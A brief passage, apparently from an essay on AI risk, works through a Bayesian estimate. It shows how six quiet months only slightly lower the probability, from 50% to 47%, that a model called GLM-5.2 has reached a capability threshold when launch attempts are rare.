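The quiet months make it only slightly more likely that the threshold lies above GLM-5.2. If people rarely try to launch such systems, the monthly probability might be only 2%, and the same six months would lower the probability that GLM-5.2 has reached the threshold from 50% to 47%.
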